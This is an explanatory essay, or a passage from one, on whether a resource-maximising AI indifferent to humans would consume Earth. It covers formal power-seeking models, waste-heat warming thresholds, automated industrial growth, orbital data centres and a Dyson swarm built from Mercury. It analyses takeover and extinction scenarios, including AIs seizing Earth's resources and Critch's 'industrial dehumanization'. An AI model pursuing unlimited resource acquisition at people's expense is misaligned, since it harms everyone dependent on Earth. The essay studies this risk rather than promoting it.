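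Abundant energy also makes it easier to lift material into space. Extracting iron from ordinary rock and lifting it out of Earth's gravity takes about 100 MJ per kilogram, even with a perfectly efficient launcher. The Sun emits enough energy in about six minutes to do this for all the iron in Earth's crust. An AI that ignores Earth's rock while it has only a few solar collectors in orbit might mine it later, when it has a Dyson swarm.

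### A formal model of the argument

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) express this reasoning mathematically, in what they present as a reply to Tipler, among others. Their model universe consists of n separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions can consume or produce resources. The model can represent space travel by preventing the agent from doing anything in a distant region until it has spent the resources needed to get there.

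The agent judges a plan by the state of the universe at the end, adding up the value it gives to each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same for every state the region could be in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the region where humans live as an example.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns all the resources the agent puts in and at some point produces something extra. Building solar panels could qualify, because the panels eventually produce more energy than was used to make them. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, then carrying it out does not harm the agent's goals, so at least one best plan will include it.

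A stronger theorem covers resources that are useful elsewhere. Let u be the most value the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from this one. If this region's resources would allow a plan worth more than u, every best plan takes resources from it. The same holds for an agent that cares about the region by at most Δu, if the plan is worth more than u + Δu.

The Bit Universe is a toy model that shows how this works. Each region contains bits that are 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X, and it can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region with three 0s and is indifferent to another region with three bits. If it leaves the second region alone, it can get only a single 1, by burning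 one 0 to change another. It can get three 1s by burning all three bits in the second region and spending the energy on the first.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone arguing that a powerful, indifferent agent would leave Earth alone must show that taking Earth's resources would use more resources than it would gain. They find this implausible, because an average square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules in living matter. They accept that computers may be easier to maintain and cool in space, but conclude that showing that space has much more energy than Earth is not enough.

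Across all of Earth's land, that living matter holds roughly 1.5 × 10²² joules, or more than 20 years of human energy use at today's rate. That is a lot of energy for an industry that is just starting. An AI that captured all of the Sun's light would collect as much in about 40 microseconds, so it would gain very little by burning forests. In the model, it would still burn them if harvesting them took less energy than it supplied.

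### What the model leaves out

Several of the model's assumptions make it easy for the agent to use every region. It acts everywhere at once, so Earth and space compete only for resources, not its attention. It also cares only about the final state, so a plan that takes a thousand extra steps is no worse than a quick one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that, unlike the agent in the model, real agents cannot calculate the perfect plan and are part of the world they act on.

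They also admit that real regions are not independent. In the model, events in one region affect other regions only through the agent's resources, so a swarm of solar collectors could never shade Earth. This makes the model too optimistic about regions the agent leaves alone.

The theorems also show only that the agent takes something from the region, which could be a single tonne of ore. In the Bit Universe it takes nearly everything, but only because burning a bit uses no resources. Real ore gets harder to extract as the best deposits run out. The model is a good argument against the claim that the AI would leave Earth alone, but it does not show how much of Earth would be left.

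In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calls the model's results unsurprising, since everyone already knew that an AI with no concern for humans would not treat them well. Designers could give the human region a high value, or limit how much value the agent can get from any amount of resources. These are serious objections to using the theorems as evidence that real AIs will be dangerous. They matter less here, because the argument that an AI would run out of iron and leave is meant to apply even to a maximiser that is indifferent to humans.

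Tarsney (2025) is also cautious in a later formal study, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the idea may not help much in predicting what an agent will do.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model needs to be informative about human extinction. They take no position on whether an AI pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would kill everyone. They compare the problem to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the Moon. If one person argues that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives, a model with a stationary Moon cannot settle the dispute, however precise it is.

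Their conditions come in the same way from a standard argument that AI would cause human extinction. The model must not treat things that matter to people, such as being alive, as basic elements, which it would do if it gave the agent a "harm" button. The agent must be able to change or dismantle almost anything, and some outcomes must represent human extinction. The model must also give the agent at least one way around its restrictions, such as making copies of itself or acting through other agents. The model's makers must have tried to represent the real world with reasonable accuracy.

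The Bit Universe doesn't meet these conditions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that humans live in one of its regions, but nothing in the model represents a human, so no number of burned bits represents extinction. Similarly, the example with ore and asteroids can show that mining on Earth continues, but it contains no farms, oceans or people.

A model that met all the conditions might be too complicated to solve. Kovarik and colleagues would like a model in which experts can find strategies and prove them nearly optimal, which is possible for some forms of poker but not for the real world. They suggest that extinction from AI could be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real. They also think researchers may be able to divide the problem into smaller parts and study each separately.

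### When the AI would have to choose

An AI can use both Earth and space only if using one doesn't prevent it from using the other. Sometimes it would.

Until an AI has industry in space, it depends on rockets with limited room, so sending more solar panels means sending fewer mining robots. A shortage of rockets would limit what the AI could do in space but not on Earth, and the obvious solution, building more rockets, would take more of Earth's metal and energy. But if only a few factories could make advanced chips, the AI would have to divide them between machines on Earth and machines in space. It might send most to space, where sunlight is stronger, and industry on Earth would then grow more slowly until the AI could make enough chips for both.

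Different growth rates can also force an AI to choose where to expand first. Suppose machines double in number every year on Earth and every six months in space. After five years, one machine kept on Earth has become 32, and one sent to space has become 1,024. To end up with the most machines, the AI should send every machine it can to space. But after those five years, in which it would have left people on Earth alone, it could return 32 of the 1,024 to Earth and lose about 3 percent of its machines in space.

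If industry grows faster on Earth, which already has mines, power stations and factories, the AI has a reason to use Earth first. Competition between AIs would strengthen that reason. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out that growing a few days faster hardly matters to a whole society of AIs, but could give one of them a much larger share of everything. AIs at war might seize whatever was closest. Soares doubts such conflicts would last long, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

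An AI might also leave Earth alone if someone defended it well enough. In the numerical example, once energy is plentiful, obtaining ordinary rock takes 3.5 hours per tonne and obtaining asteroid iron takes 4.5. If the AI had to spend more than an hour per tonne fighting for the rock, it would go to the asteroid. Moravec expected robots to avoid war for a similar reason, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". After a takeover, humans could no longer put up such a defence, but a rival AI might. The rival would then decide what happened to the people living there.

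Finally, the AI might have a goal it can fully achieve. An AI that wanted only ten billion tonnes of iron would eventually stop mining. It might never go to space, since mines on Earth already produce that much in a little over six years. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss agents that accept any plan that is good enough, an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon in 1956. They doubt such agents would necessarily be safe, because one way to be sure of reaching a target is to build a powerful second agent to pursue it, and the second agent might not stop there.

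Even without any of these limits, heat could eventually make Earth a worse place to put machines, because every new factory would warm the planet and make the others harder to cool.

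## How industry on Earth would heat the planet

Waste heat from factories can leave Earth only as infrared radiation, so the planet's surface warms until it radiates the extra heat to space. A little of the energy factories use does not become heat immediately. Iron stores some of the energy used to separate it from oxygen and releases it when it rusts, and a rocket leaving Earth carries some away.

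Waste heat from human energy use currently warms the planet very little. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. But switching to clean energy would not eliminate waste heat, because a nuclear power station still releases heat even though it emits no carbon dioxide.

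### The energy balance

Balbi and Lingam use a simple model to work out how much a planet warms as its inhabitants use more energy. Sunlight near Earth carries 1,360 watts per square metre, or 340 averaged over the whole globe. Earth reflects about 30 percent of it and absorbs the other 238. The temperature settles where the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight, A is the share that Earth reflects, and Q is the waste heat per square metre. T is the surface temperature in kelvin and σ is a physical constant. τ accounts for the greenhouse effect and is smaller when the atmosphere sends more of the surface's radiation back down.

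Because of the fourth power, a surface that is 1 percent warmer radiates about 4 percent more. Earth's average temperature is about 288 K (15 °C), and solving the equation for the temperature rise gives:

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

If waste heat reached 20.5 watts per square metre, it would add 8.6 percent to the 238 watts per square metre from the Sun. The fourth root of 1.086 is about 1.021, so the temperature would rise by 2.1 percent of 288 K, or 6 K.

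Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with detailed climate simulations of the heat that the United States and western Europe might produce in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K, so the formula seems roughly right but a little low.

### Three thresholds

Balbi and Lingam discuss three levels of warming that would threaten life. The table shows how much waste heat would cause each level, according to their formula, and how many times today's energy use would have to double to produce it.

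| Warming | Expected effect | Waste heat (W/m²) | Multiple of today's | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Collapse of biodiversity | 20 | 510 | 9.0 |
| 12 K | Severe heat stress for placental mammals | 42 | 1,060 | 10.0 |
| 42 K | Moist greenhouse | 172 | 4,300 | 12.1 |

The 6 K figure comes from models in which the loss of one species leads to the loss of others that depend on it. At 12 K, large parts of the world would be too hot for placental mammals, including humans, to shed their body heat. Cooler regions might still be bearable, so neither threshold makes all of Earth uninhabitable.

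Warming of 42 K would bring Earth to 330 K, the temperature at which a moist greenhouse typically begins, though studies' estimates of that threshold vary by about 10 K in either direction. Earth would take many millions of years to lose its oceans this way, and people would die of heat or hunger long before then.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets its limit at 100 °C, the boiling point of water. Under Balbi and Lingam's formula, Earth would reach that temperature after 13.4 doublings of energy use, little more than one doubling after the moist greenhouse. If energy use keeps doubling, even a large disagreement about the fatal temperature changes the date only slightly.

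Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by about 1 percent a year would make its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth, which for Earth was around 1800. Their formula gives about 970 years to reach 6 K of warming and 1,180 years to reach 42 K, so the 1,000-year figure fits the lower threshold better. Starting from today's energy use, 1 percent growth would cause 6 K of warming in about 630 years and 42 K in about 840 years.

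Their paper also gives a much lower limit, which is probably a mistake. It puts the end of habitability at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use. That is only 15 to 50 times what humans use now, and by the paper's own formula it would warm Earth by 0.2 to 0.6 K. Entering sunlight as a multiple of what Earth receives, instead of in watts per square metre, produces this low limit.

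### How fast an automated economy could grow

An economy without human workers could grow much faster than 1 percent a year, because it could manufacture its own workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast. Binder calculates that if robots and computers replaced all the workers, the whole system of mines, steelworks, power stations and factories could build a copy of itself in about a year, with no new technology except the AI and robots needed to replace people.

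The first part of Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, accounts for the cost of robots, more expensive mining and energy, and construction delays one at a time. With all of these included, output doubles every 1.2 years if factories run around the clock except for normal maintenance, or every nine months if they never stop.

An AI could use up the good iron ore and keep expanding its industry on Earth at nearly the same speed. Binder expects iron mines to need about 1.5 times as much equipment for the same output over the first several doublings. For all metals together, poorer ores lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 per year. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of it. An economy that ran on solar or nuclear power would take closer to two years to double.

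Growth would also start slowly, since today's factories make too many consumer goods and too few machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again. If energy production then doubled every year, the formula gives 6 K of warming about 13 years after full automation and 42 K after about 16.

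Other estimates vary widely:

- The research group Forethought, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), tentatively expects the number of robots to double in about a year at first, although its appendix also says "a few years". It thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days.
- 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites a model from the research group Epoch AI in which output grows by 30 percent a year once general-purpose robots cost less than $10,000.
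- Binder's central estimate in a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is four to eight months, if factories switch to cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and bring back some older production methods that need more labour but fewer machines.
- The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks for the physical limit. Thin solar panels designed to last only a year could supply enough energy to double the power system every ten days to a month. This is a limit on speed, not a forecast, and Binder thinks robots and computer chips might take longer to copy.

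The next table turns doubling times into dates, assuming that energy use grows as fast as output and starts from today's level.

| Doubling time | Years to 6 K | Years to 12 K | Years to 42 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years (1% a year) | 630 | 700 | 840 |
| 2.6 years (30% a year) | 24 | 27 | 32 |
| 2 years | 18 | 20 | 24 |
| 1 year | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 5 | 6 |

With yearly doubling, there would be little warning. After five years, waste heat would have warmed Earth by only 0.4 K. The warming would reach 3 K after eight years, nearly 12 K after ten, and 22 K after eleven.

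None of this makes such growth likely. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how probable it is. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) also reports that the historical data statistically rule out the steady 1 percent growth that Balbi and Lingam assume. These objections matter a great deal for forecasting, but less for the argument about iron, which already assumes an AI that wants to grow without limit and can run industry by itself. In that case, the number of doublings matters more than whether they come at regular intervals.

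### Why the thresholds could come earlier or later

The formula gives the temperature Earth would eventually settle at, but the oceans take time to warm. If the heat mixed into the top 70 to 200 metres of water, then under yearly doubling Earth would reach each threshold one to two years later than in the table.

On the other hand, the formula leaves out most of the ways in which warming causes more warming. Warm air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and water. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect that to cause around 3 K of warming. Balbi and Lingam's formula would give only 1.2 K for the same amount of heat. If waste heat had the same effect as carbon dioxide, 6 K of warming would take about 8 watts per square metre, which industry would reach after 7.6 doublings.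 If industry doubled every year, the stronger warming would roughly cancel out the delay from the oceans.

The formula also leaves out greenhouse gases from the industry itself. An AI that burned coal would warm the planet much sooner, and Binder notes that coal could power growth for far longer than oil.

If industry doubled every year, greater efficiency would delay the heating only briefly. If the AI produced a tenth as much heat for the same output, it would reach each threshold 3.3 doublings later, which is a little over three years.

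### Whether the heat would drive the machines away

Waste heat gives an AI a good reason to build in space, so the prediction that it will go there looks stronger when heat is considered. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests moving data centres to space, where radiators could release the heat without warming Earth. Balbi and Lingam also see expansion into space as a way for a civilisation to keep growing without overheating its planet.

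But an indifferent AI would move when the heat became a problem for its machines, and the heat would endanger people well before that. Manufacturers rate ordinary computer chips for surroundings of up to about 70 °C, industrial chips for 85 °C and many car chips for 125 °C. The average temperature in a moist greenhouse is about 57 °C, below all three limits. Some places would be much hotter, but the AI could put its machines in cooler ones.

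Warmer surroundings would make machines less efficient long before they failed. A perfect engine running on steam at 800 K could turn 64 percent of the heat into work on today's Earth, and 59 percent if the surroundings were at 330 K. Solar panels lose roughly 0.4 percent of their output for each degree of warming, so this 42 K rise would cut their output by about 17 percent. Computers would need more powerful cooling. An AI might accept all of this rather than abandon a planet full of working factories.

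Machines could still overheat first if they were packed closely together. If an AI put all its industry on a tenth of Earth's land, waste heat averaging 20 watts per square metre over the whole planet would be about 700 watts per square metre in the industrial areas, twice the average sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. The AI would have to spread its machines out or carry the heat away with wind and seawater. Either would protect the machines but expose everyone else to more of the heat.

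If several AIs shared Earth, each would have even less reason to limit its industry. A single AI that built another power station would bear all the harm that the extra heat did to its other machines, while an AI that owned a hundredth of the world's industry would bear only about a hundredth of that harm and still get all the station's electricity.

Earth would not cool down if the AI put new factories in space but kept its existing ones on Earth running. Industry that had doubled ten times would keep the planet about 12 K warmer for as long as it ran. If the AI switched it off, the surface would start to cool, because waste heat does not build up in the air as carbon dioxide does.

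The scientist James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis that living things help to keep Earth fit for life, was more hopeful about people's chances. Lovelock wrote about intelligent machines in the 2019 book *Novacene*. In one extract, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, Lovelock (2020) argues that the machines will need humans and the rest of the living world to keep Earth cool, "initially at least". They would need it cool because, according to another extract, *Gaia's Fever*, even silicon-based intelligence could not cope once Earth's average temperature passed 47 °C.

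Lovelock's concern is that at 47 °C, although chips would still work, the planet would keep heating itself until it resembled Venus, where no ordinary machine could last. That would give an AI a reason to keep Earth below 47 °C. But by Balbi and Lingam's formula, Earth would reach 47 °C after 11.6 doublings of energy use, which is more than a year and a half after the 12 K threshold if energy use doubles every year. An AI that kept to Lovelock's limit could therefore still let Earth become far too hot for most people.

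The AI might not need living things to cool the planet. Plants and plankton help mainly by removing carbon dioxide from the air, which is far too slow to offset industrial heat that doubles every year. Euronews (2019) reports that the machines Lovelock described might instead cover large areas with mirrors. They might later remake Earth to suit themselves, and Lovelock expected that organic life would then probably die out.

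Mirrors or sunshades would not necessarily save people. To keep Earth at its present temperature after nine doublings, an AI would have to block nearly 9 percent of the sunlight the planet now absorbs. After twelve doublings, it would have to block about 70 percent, which would keep the machines cool but leave crops with less than a third of the light they get now.

### Covering the land with solar panels

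Solar power on the ground heats the planet less than nuclear power does, because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed Earth anyway. Extra heat comes only from light that the ground would otherwise have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, this is:

Q = P × (A − Aₚ)/(1 − Aₚ)

P is the sunlight that the panels absorb, and Aₚ is the share of incoming sunlight that they reflect. For perfectly black panels, the extra heat is 30 percent of P. Even if such panels covered the entire planet, the average temperature would rise by 27 K, which is not enough to cause a moist greenhouse.

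The 30 percent figure is based on panels that turn all the light they absorb into useful power. If they turned a quarter of it into electricity, the model would give 1.2 units of extra heat for every unit of electricity, slightly worse than an ideal nuclear plant that turned all its energy into electricity. But the model treats all the sunlight Earth reflects as coming from the ground. Clouds and air reflect most of it, and panels underneath would not change that. The real effect would depend on where the panels were, with a lot of heat added in a bright desert and very little over a dark forest.

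For people, losing land would probably be worse than the heat. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that solar panels on all of Earth's land would supply about 6 petawatts, nearly 300 times today's energy use. Reaching that level would take a little over eight doublings. An AI that relied on these panels would cover all farmland before waste heat could reach the 6 K threshold, and most of it a doubling or two earlier.

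The AI could find enough iron to do this. Binder calculates that such a system would need about 164 billion tonnes, mostly for batteries and the towers that carry power lines. This is nearly twice the iron in today's ore reserves, but well under the amount in known resources. Copper would run short sooner, because known resources would be enough for less than a third of the land. To cover the rest, the AI would need to find more copper or use other metals.

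An AI could avoid taking so much land by using nuclear power. Fission fuel is plentiful, and the oceans contain enough fusion fuel to supply energy at the 42 K level for several million years. However, Binder considers fusion speculative and expects large nuclear plants to take a long time to build. Nuclear power would leave more room for farms at first, but it would let the AI keep growing until the heat ruined those farms.

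### Air, water and industrial dehumanization

Heavy industry would also add oxygen to the air if an AI used electricity to separate iron from rock. Extracting 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the iron in the crust this way would release as much oxygen as the atmosphere now contains. Oxygen would then make up about 35 percent of the air instead of 21 percent, and even damp forests would burn easily.

Lovelock worried about the opposite, that oxygen would fall once machines had replaced green plants. That would take so long that people would run out of food well before they ran out of oxygen. If all the living matter on Earth burned or rotted, it would use up only about 0.1 percent of the oxygen in the air.

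An industry at the 6 K threshold would produce about 10 petawatts of heat. Removing this heat by evaporation would take about 130,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, roughly three times the flow of all the world's rivers. The AI would therefore have to use mostly seawater, and the evaporation would add water vapour to the air.

The computer scientist Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the scenario in which a machine economy covers farmland with solar panels, calls this kind of slow process "industrial dehumanization". In it, companies automate one industry after another until the economy no longer needs or serves people, who then die from pollution, shortages and armed conflict. Critch has estimated a chance of about 50 percent that humanity dies out this way, and a further 35 percent chance that it dies out because people lose control of one of the first AIs with general abilities like a human's.

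Those numbers are personal judgements and much higher than many researchers would give. One objection is that AIs able to run the whole economy could probably kill people by other means before pollution did. Critch accepts this for an extinction completed within the next decade, but thinks the slower process could become unstoppable in the 2030s and kill the last people in the 2040s.

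## Building in space and what it does to Earth's sunlight

An AI that put all its new industry in space would stop adding waste heat to Earth. It could still make the planet uninhabitable, because machines that collect sunlight close to the Sun block it from reaching anything farther out. A few machines would make no difference, so the danger depends on how fast industry in space could grow from a small start.

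### Starting with a seed

An AI would need to launch only a seed, a small set of self-copying machines. On the Moon, the seed would unfold its solar panels and use the power to dig up and melt rock. It would turn the rock's silicon, aluminium and iron into more panels, then use the extra power to build more diggers and furnaces, and eventually a second seed.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate how small such a seed could be, as part of a study of whether a civilisation could spread to other galaxies. Their upper limit is a detailed 1980 design weighing 500 tonnes. At the other extreme, they point out that a one-gram acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large structure, which then makes more acorns. They settle on 30 grams for the self-copying machine and its AI, not counting the rocket and other equipment that would travel with it. This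 assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that machines can take over any task.

How fast a machine copies itself matters more than how much it weighs. The 1980 design would take 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it gathers fuel slowly. Ten doublings would therefore take 5,000 years, compared with ten years for a machine that copied itself every year.

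Computer chips would probably be the hardest part to make away from Earth. If the machines could produce 99 percent of their own mass, each tonne of chips and other parts from Earth would be enough for 100 tonnes of new machinery. The industry could grow quickly this way, but the AI would have to keep Earth's chip factories running, along with the mines and power stations that supply them, until it could make chips elsewhere.

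### What it costs to put computers in orbit

Several companies already want to build data centres in orbit. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission approved up to a million data centre satellites for the rocket company SpaceX (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). SpaceX must have one satellite in place by November 2033 and all of them by November 2040.

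The main attraction is sunlight. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. The main obstacle is the launch price, about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought estimated what a one-gigawatt data centre would cost over five years:

| Data centre | Cost over five years |
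|---|---|
| On the ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On the ground, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| In orbit, launched at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, launched at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launched at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

Chips and other computing equipment account for about $26 billion in every case. The two cheaper orbital options also assume lighter equipment.

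Forethought worries more about broken chips, which nobody could replace, than about cooling. If 9 percent of the chips failed each year, a satellite would lose 38 percent of its computing power in five years. Many people expect cooling to be the biggest problem, since a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. Forethought estimates that radiators would make up 2 to 5 percent of the total cost, less than data centres on the ground spend on cooling, although nobody has used radiators like these in space on that scale.

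Other estimates are less favourable to orbit. The consultancy BCG estimates that orbital data centres would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on the ground today, and still about 1.5 times as much in a decade. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reviews four independent cost models, whose results range from about 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's licence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* objects that Forethought assumes chips fail no more often in space than on Earth. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, Forethought finds that orbit saves only about 5 percent, so a modestly higher failure rate in space could make orbit the more expensive option.

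The number of launches is another limit. SpaceX wants to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which it says would take thousands of launches annually. Canales counts about 145 launches a year that US authorities have approved or cleared for Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Forethought expects little of the world's computing power to be in orbit before 2030, but thinks most new capacity could go there during the 2030s. Both forecasts assume that AI has not transformed the economy by then.

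SpaceX plans to launch its first AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest and to build an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that factories on the Moon could help to add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year, according to Universe Today. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts. Musk also expects the profits from orbital data centres to pay for "self-growing bases on the moon". He calls the million satellites a first step towards harnessing the Sun's full power in a memo quoted in Telecompetitor's *SpaceX Acquires xAI as Musk Eyes Space-Based Data Centers*. But SpaceX warned investors in an earlier filing that orbital computing and industry on the Moon "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI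 space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

These costs are weak evidence about whether an AI could expand into space. A data centre company has to launch every satellite, so a high price per kilogram can make its business unprofitable, but an AI with a working seed would have to launch it only once. At today's price, putting a 500-tonne seed into low orbit would cost about $750 million, or 2 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground. Sending it on to the Moon would cost several times more, but still far less than the data centre. The hard part is designing machines that can copy themselves, which cheaper rockets would not make easier.

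A million satellites would not noticeably dim the Sun either. If each had 257 square metres of solar panels, as SpaceX's next internet satellites will, they would cover about two millionths of the Earth's disc. Astronomers worry instead that satellites will reflect too much sunlight at night. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* said they would be visible from everybody's backyard.

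### The plan to take Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how an industry could grow large enough to collect nearly all of the Sun's light. Their Dyson swarm would orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, and Mercury would supply the material. A sphere with that radius has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. If half of Mercury's mass went into collectors covering it, they would weigh 3.9 kg per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

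The plan works as a loop:

1. Machines on Mercury build one square kilometre of solar panels.
2. A third of the sunlight that the panels catch becomes usable power.
3. A tenth of this power throws material into space, probably with electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into processing the material or escapes as waste heat.
4. Half of the material becomes new collectors, which take five years to make and put in the right orbit.
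5. The new collectors beam their power back to Mercury, which lets the machines launch more material.

The first square kilometre of collectors would provide about 3 gigawatts. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 MJ, so a tenth of that power could lift 33 kg a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material would make about 670 square kilometres of collectors. The first five-year cycle would therefore increase the power supply several hundredfold.

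Later cycles overlap because each collector starts work as soon as it is in place. Growth then settles at one doubling about every eight months. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, and that most of its mass would leave in the last four years. Four years is about six doublings, so at the start of that period the machines would have removed only about 1/64 of the planet.

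Because the growth is exponential, the total time depends little on the details. A seed a thousand times larger would save ten doublings, or less than seven years. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that building the swarm will take a small number of cycles as long as the loop works at all.

The loop might fail because of equipment the plan leaves out. The plan covers energy and collectors, but not the diggers, furnaces and launchers, which by the end would have to lift about ten trillion tonnes every second. The AI would need to expand this equipment as fast as its power supply, using some of Mercury's material to build it.

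### Whether Mercury could shed the heat

Critics have mostly focused on heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all the Sun's power reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 K, and iron and rock melt at about 2,000 K.

The figure of 97,000 K is too high for the plan Armstrong and Sandberg describe. New collectors take five years to get into position, so the swarm would cover less than 1 percent of the Sun when the last of Mercury's material was launched. The power reaching Mercury would peak at roughly 6 × 10²³ watts. The objection still holds, because that would heat the surface to nearly 20,000 K.

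If the AI limited its power use so that Mercury could radiate away the waste heat, taking the planet apart would take much longer. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* assumes that half of the power lifts material and half becomes heat, in which case the work would take about 50 years at 4,000 K, 840 years at 2,000 K and 13,500 years at 1,000 K. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the power lifts material, which would produce nine times as much heat per kilogram lifted and make the work take nine times as long at each temperature.

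Some ways of dealing with the heat look unpromising. Pushing it down into Mercury would melt the whole planet within hours at full solar power. The AI could cover the ground in tungsten, which melts at about 3,700 K, but the equipment that receives the power would probably fail before the tungsten melted. Tossing rock a few hundred metres up for a passing spacecraft to catch looks more promising, because much of the heat would then end up in the spacecraft, which could radiate it away from the planet.

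In an earlier version of the objection, a critic argued that mirrors cannot make Mercury hotter than the Sun's surface. Mirrors do have this limit, but Sandberg replied that it does not apply because the plan turns sunlight into electricity or microwaves before sending it to Mercury. He accepted that waste heat might slow mining concentrated in one place, and saw this as a reason to mine many asteroids at once. He was more concerned about how to decide which machines to build at each stage.

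Sandberg also now prefers much lighter collectors, which would avoid most of the heat problem. The original paper suggested films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by stiffer struts. Iron films this thin would weigh about 1/500 as much as the half-millimetre sheets, not counting the struts. The AI would then have to lift only about 0.2 percent of Mercury, which at 1,000 K would take about 45 years instead of 13,500.

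The lightest collectors would not need to orbit. Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits, and this push could hold a perfectly reflecting sheet in place if the sheet weighed less than about 1.5 grams per square metre. A complete sphere of such sheets at Mercury's distance from the Sun would weigh about 6 × 10¹⁹ kg, less than 3 percent of the mass of the asteroid belt. Sandberg therefore thinks that the largest asteroids would provide enough material without the need to dismantle Mercury. An AI could then block Earth's sunlight without dismantling any planet.

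### How Earth would lose its daylight

A swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would block some of Earth's sunlight. If the collectors were evenly spread, covering 10% of the sphere at that distance would block 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth, and other shares would scale the same way. The next table assumes that coverage doubles every eight months until the swarm is complete, which would happen about five years after the last material left Mercury.

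| Years before completion | Sunlight that Earth has lost |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 0 | nearly all |

For about 30 years, people would notice little except a growing number of objects near the Sun. Nearly all of the loss of sunlight would come in the last two or three years. If heat slowed the work on Mercury, sunlight would fade over decades or centuries instead, though lighter collectors could make the final dimming fast again.

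Whether Earth would then freeze, as people usually say it would, depends on where the AI sends its waste heat. Energy that the AI uses inside the swarm ends up as heat, which the swarm has to radiate. If it radiated the heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power as it does now, but as infrared radiation from machinery at about 630 K. The planet might stay fairly warm, but it would be permanently dark. Plants cannot grow in infrared light, so farming would end whether or not Earth froze.

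Earth would get colder if the AI sent the energy somewhere else, for example in beams that push probes towards other stars. By Balbi and Lingam's formula for Earth's temperature, the planet would eventually cool by about 9 K if it lost 12 percent of its sunlight with nothing to replace it, and by nearly 30 K if it lost 35 percent. If all the incoming energy stopped at once, the air would cool by about 2 K a day at first, although heat from the oceans would slow the cooling.

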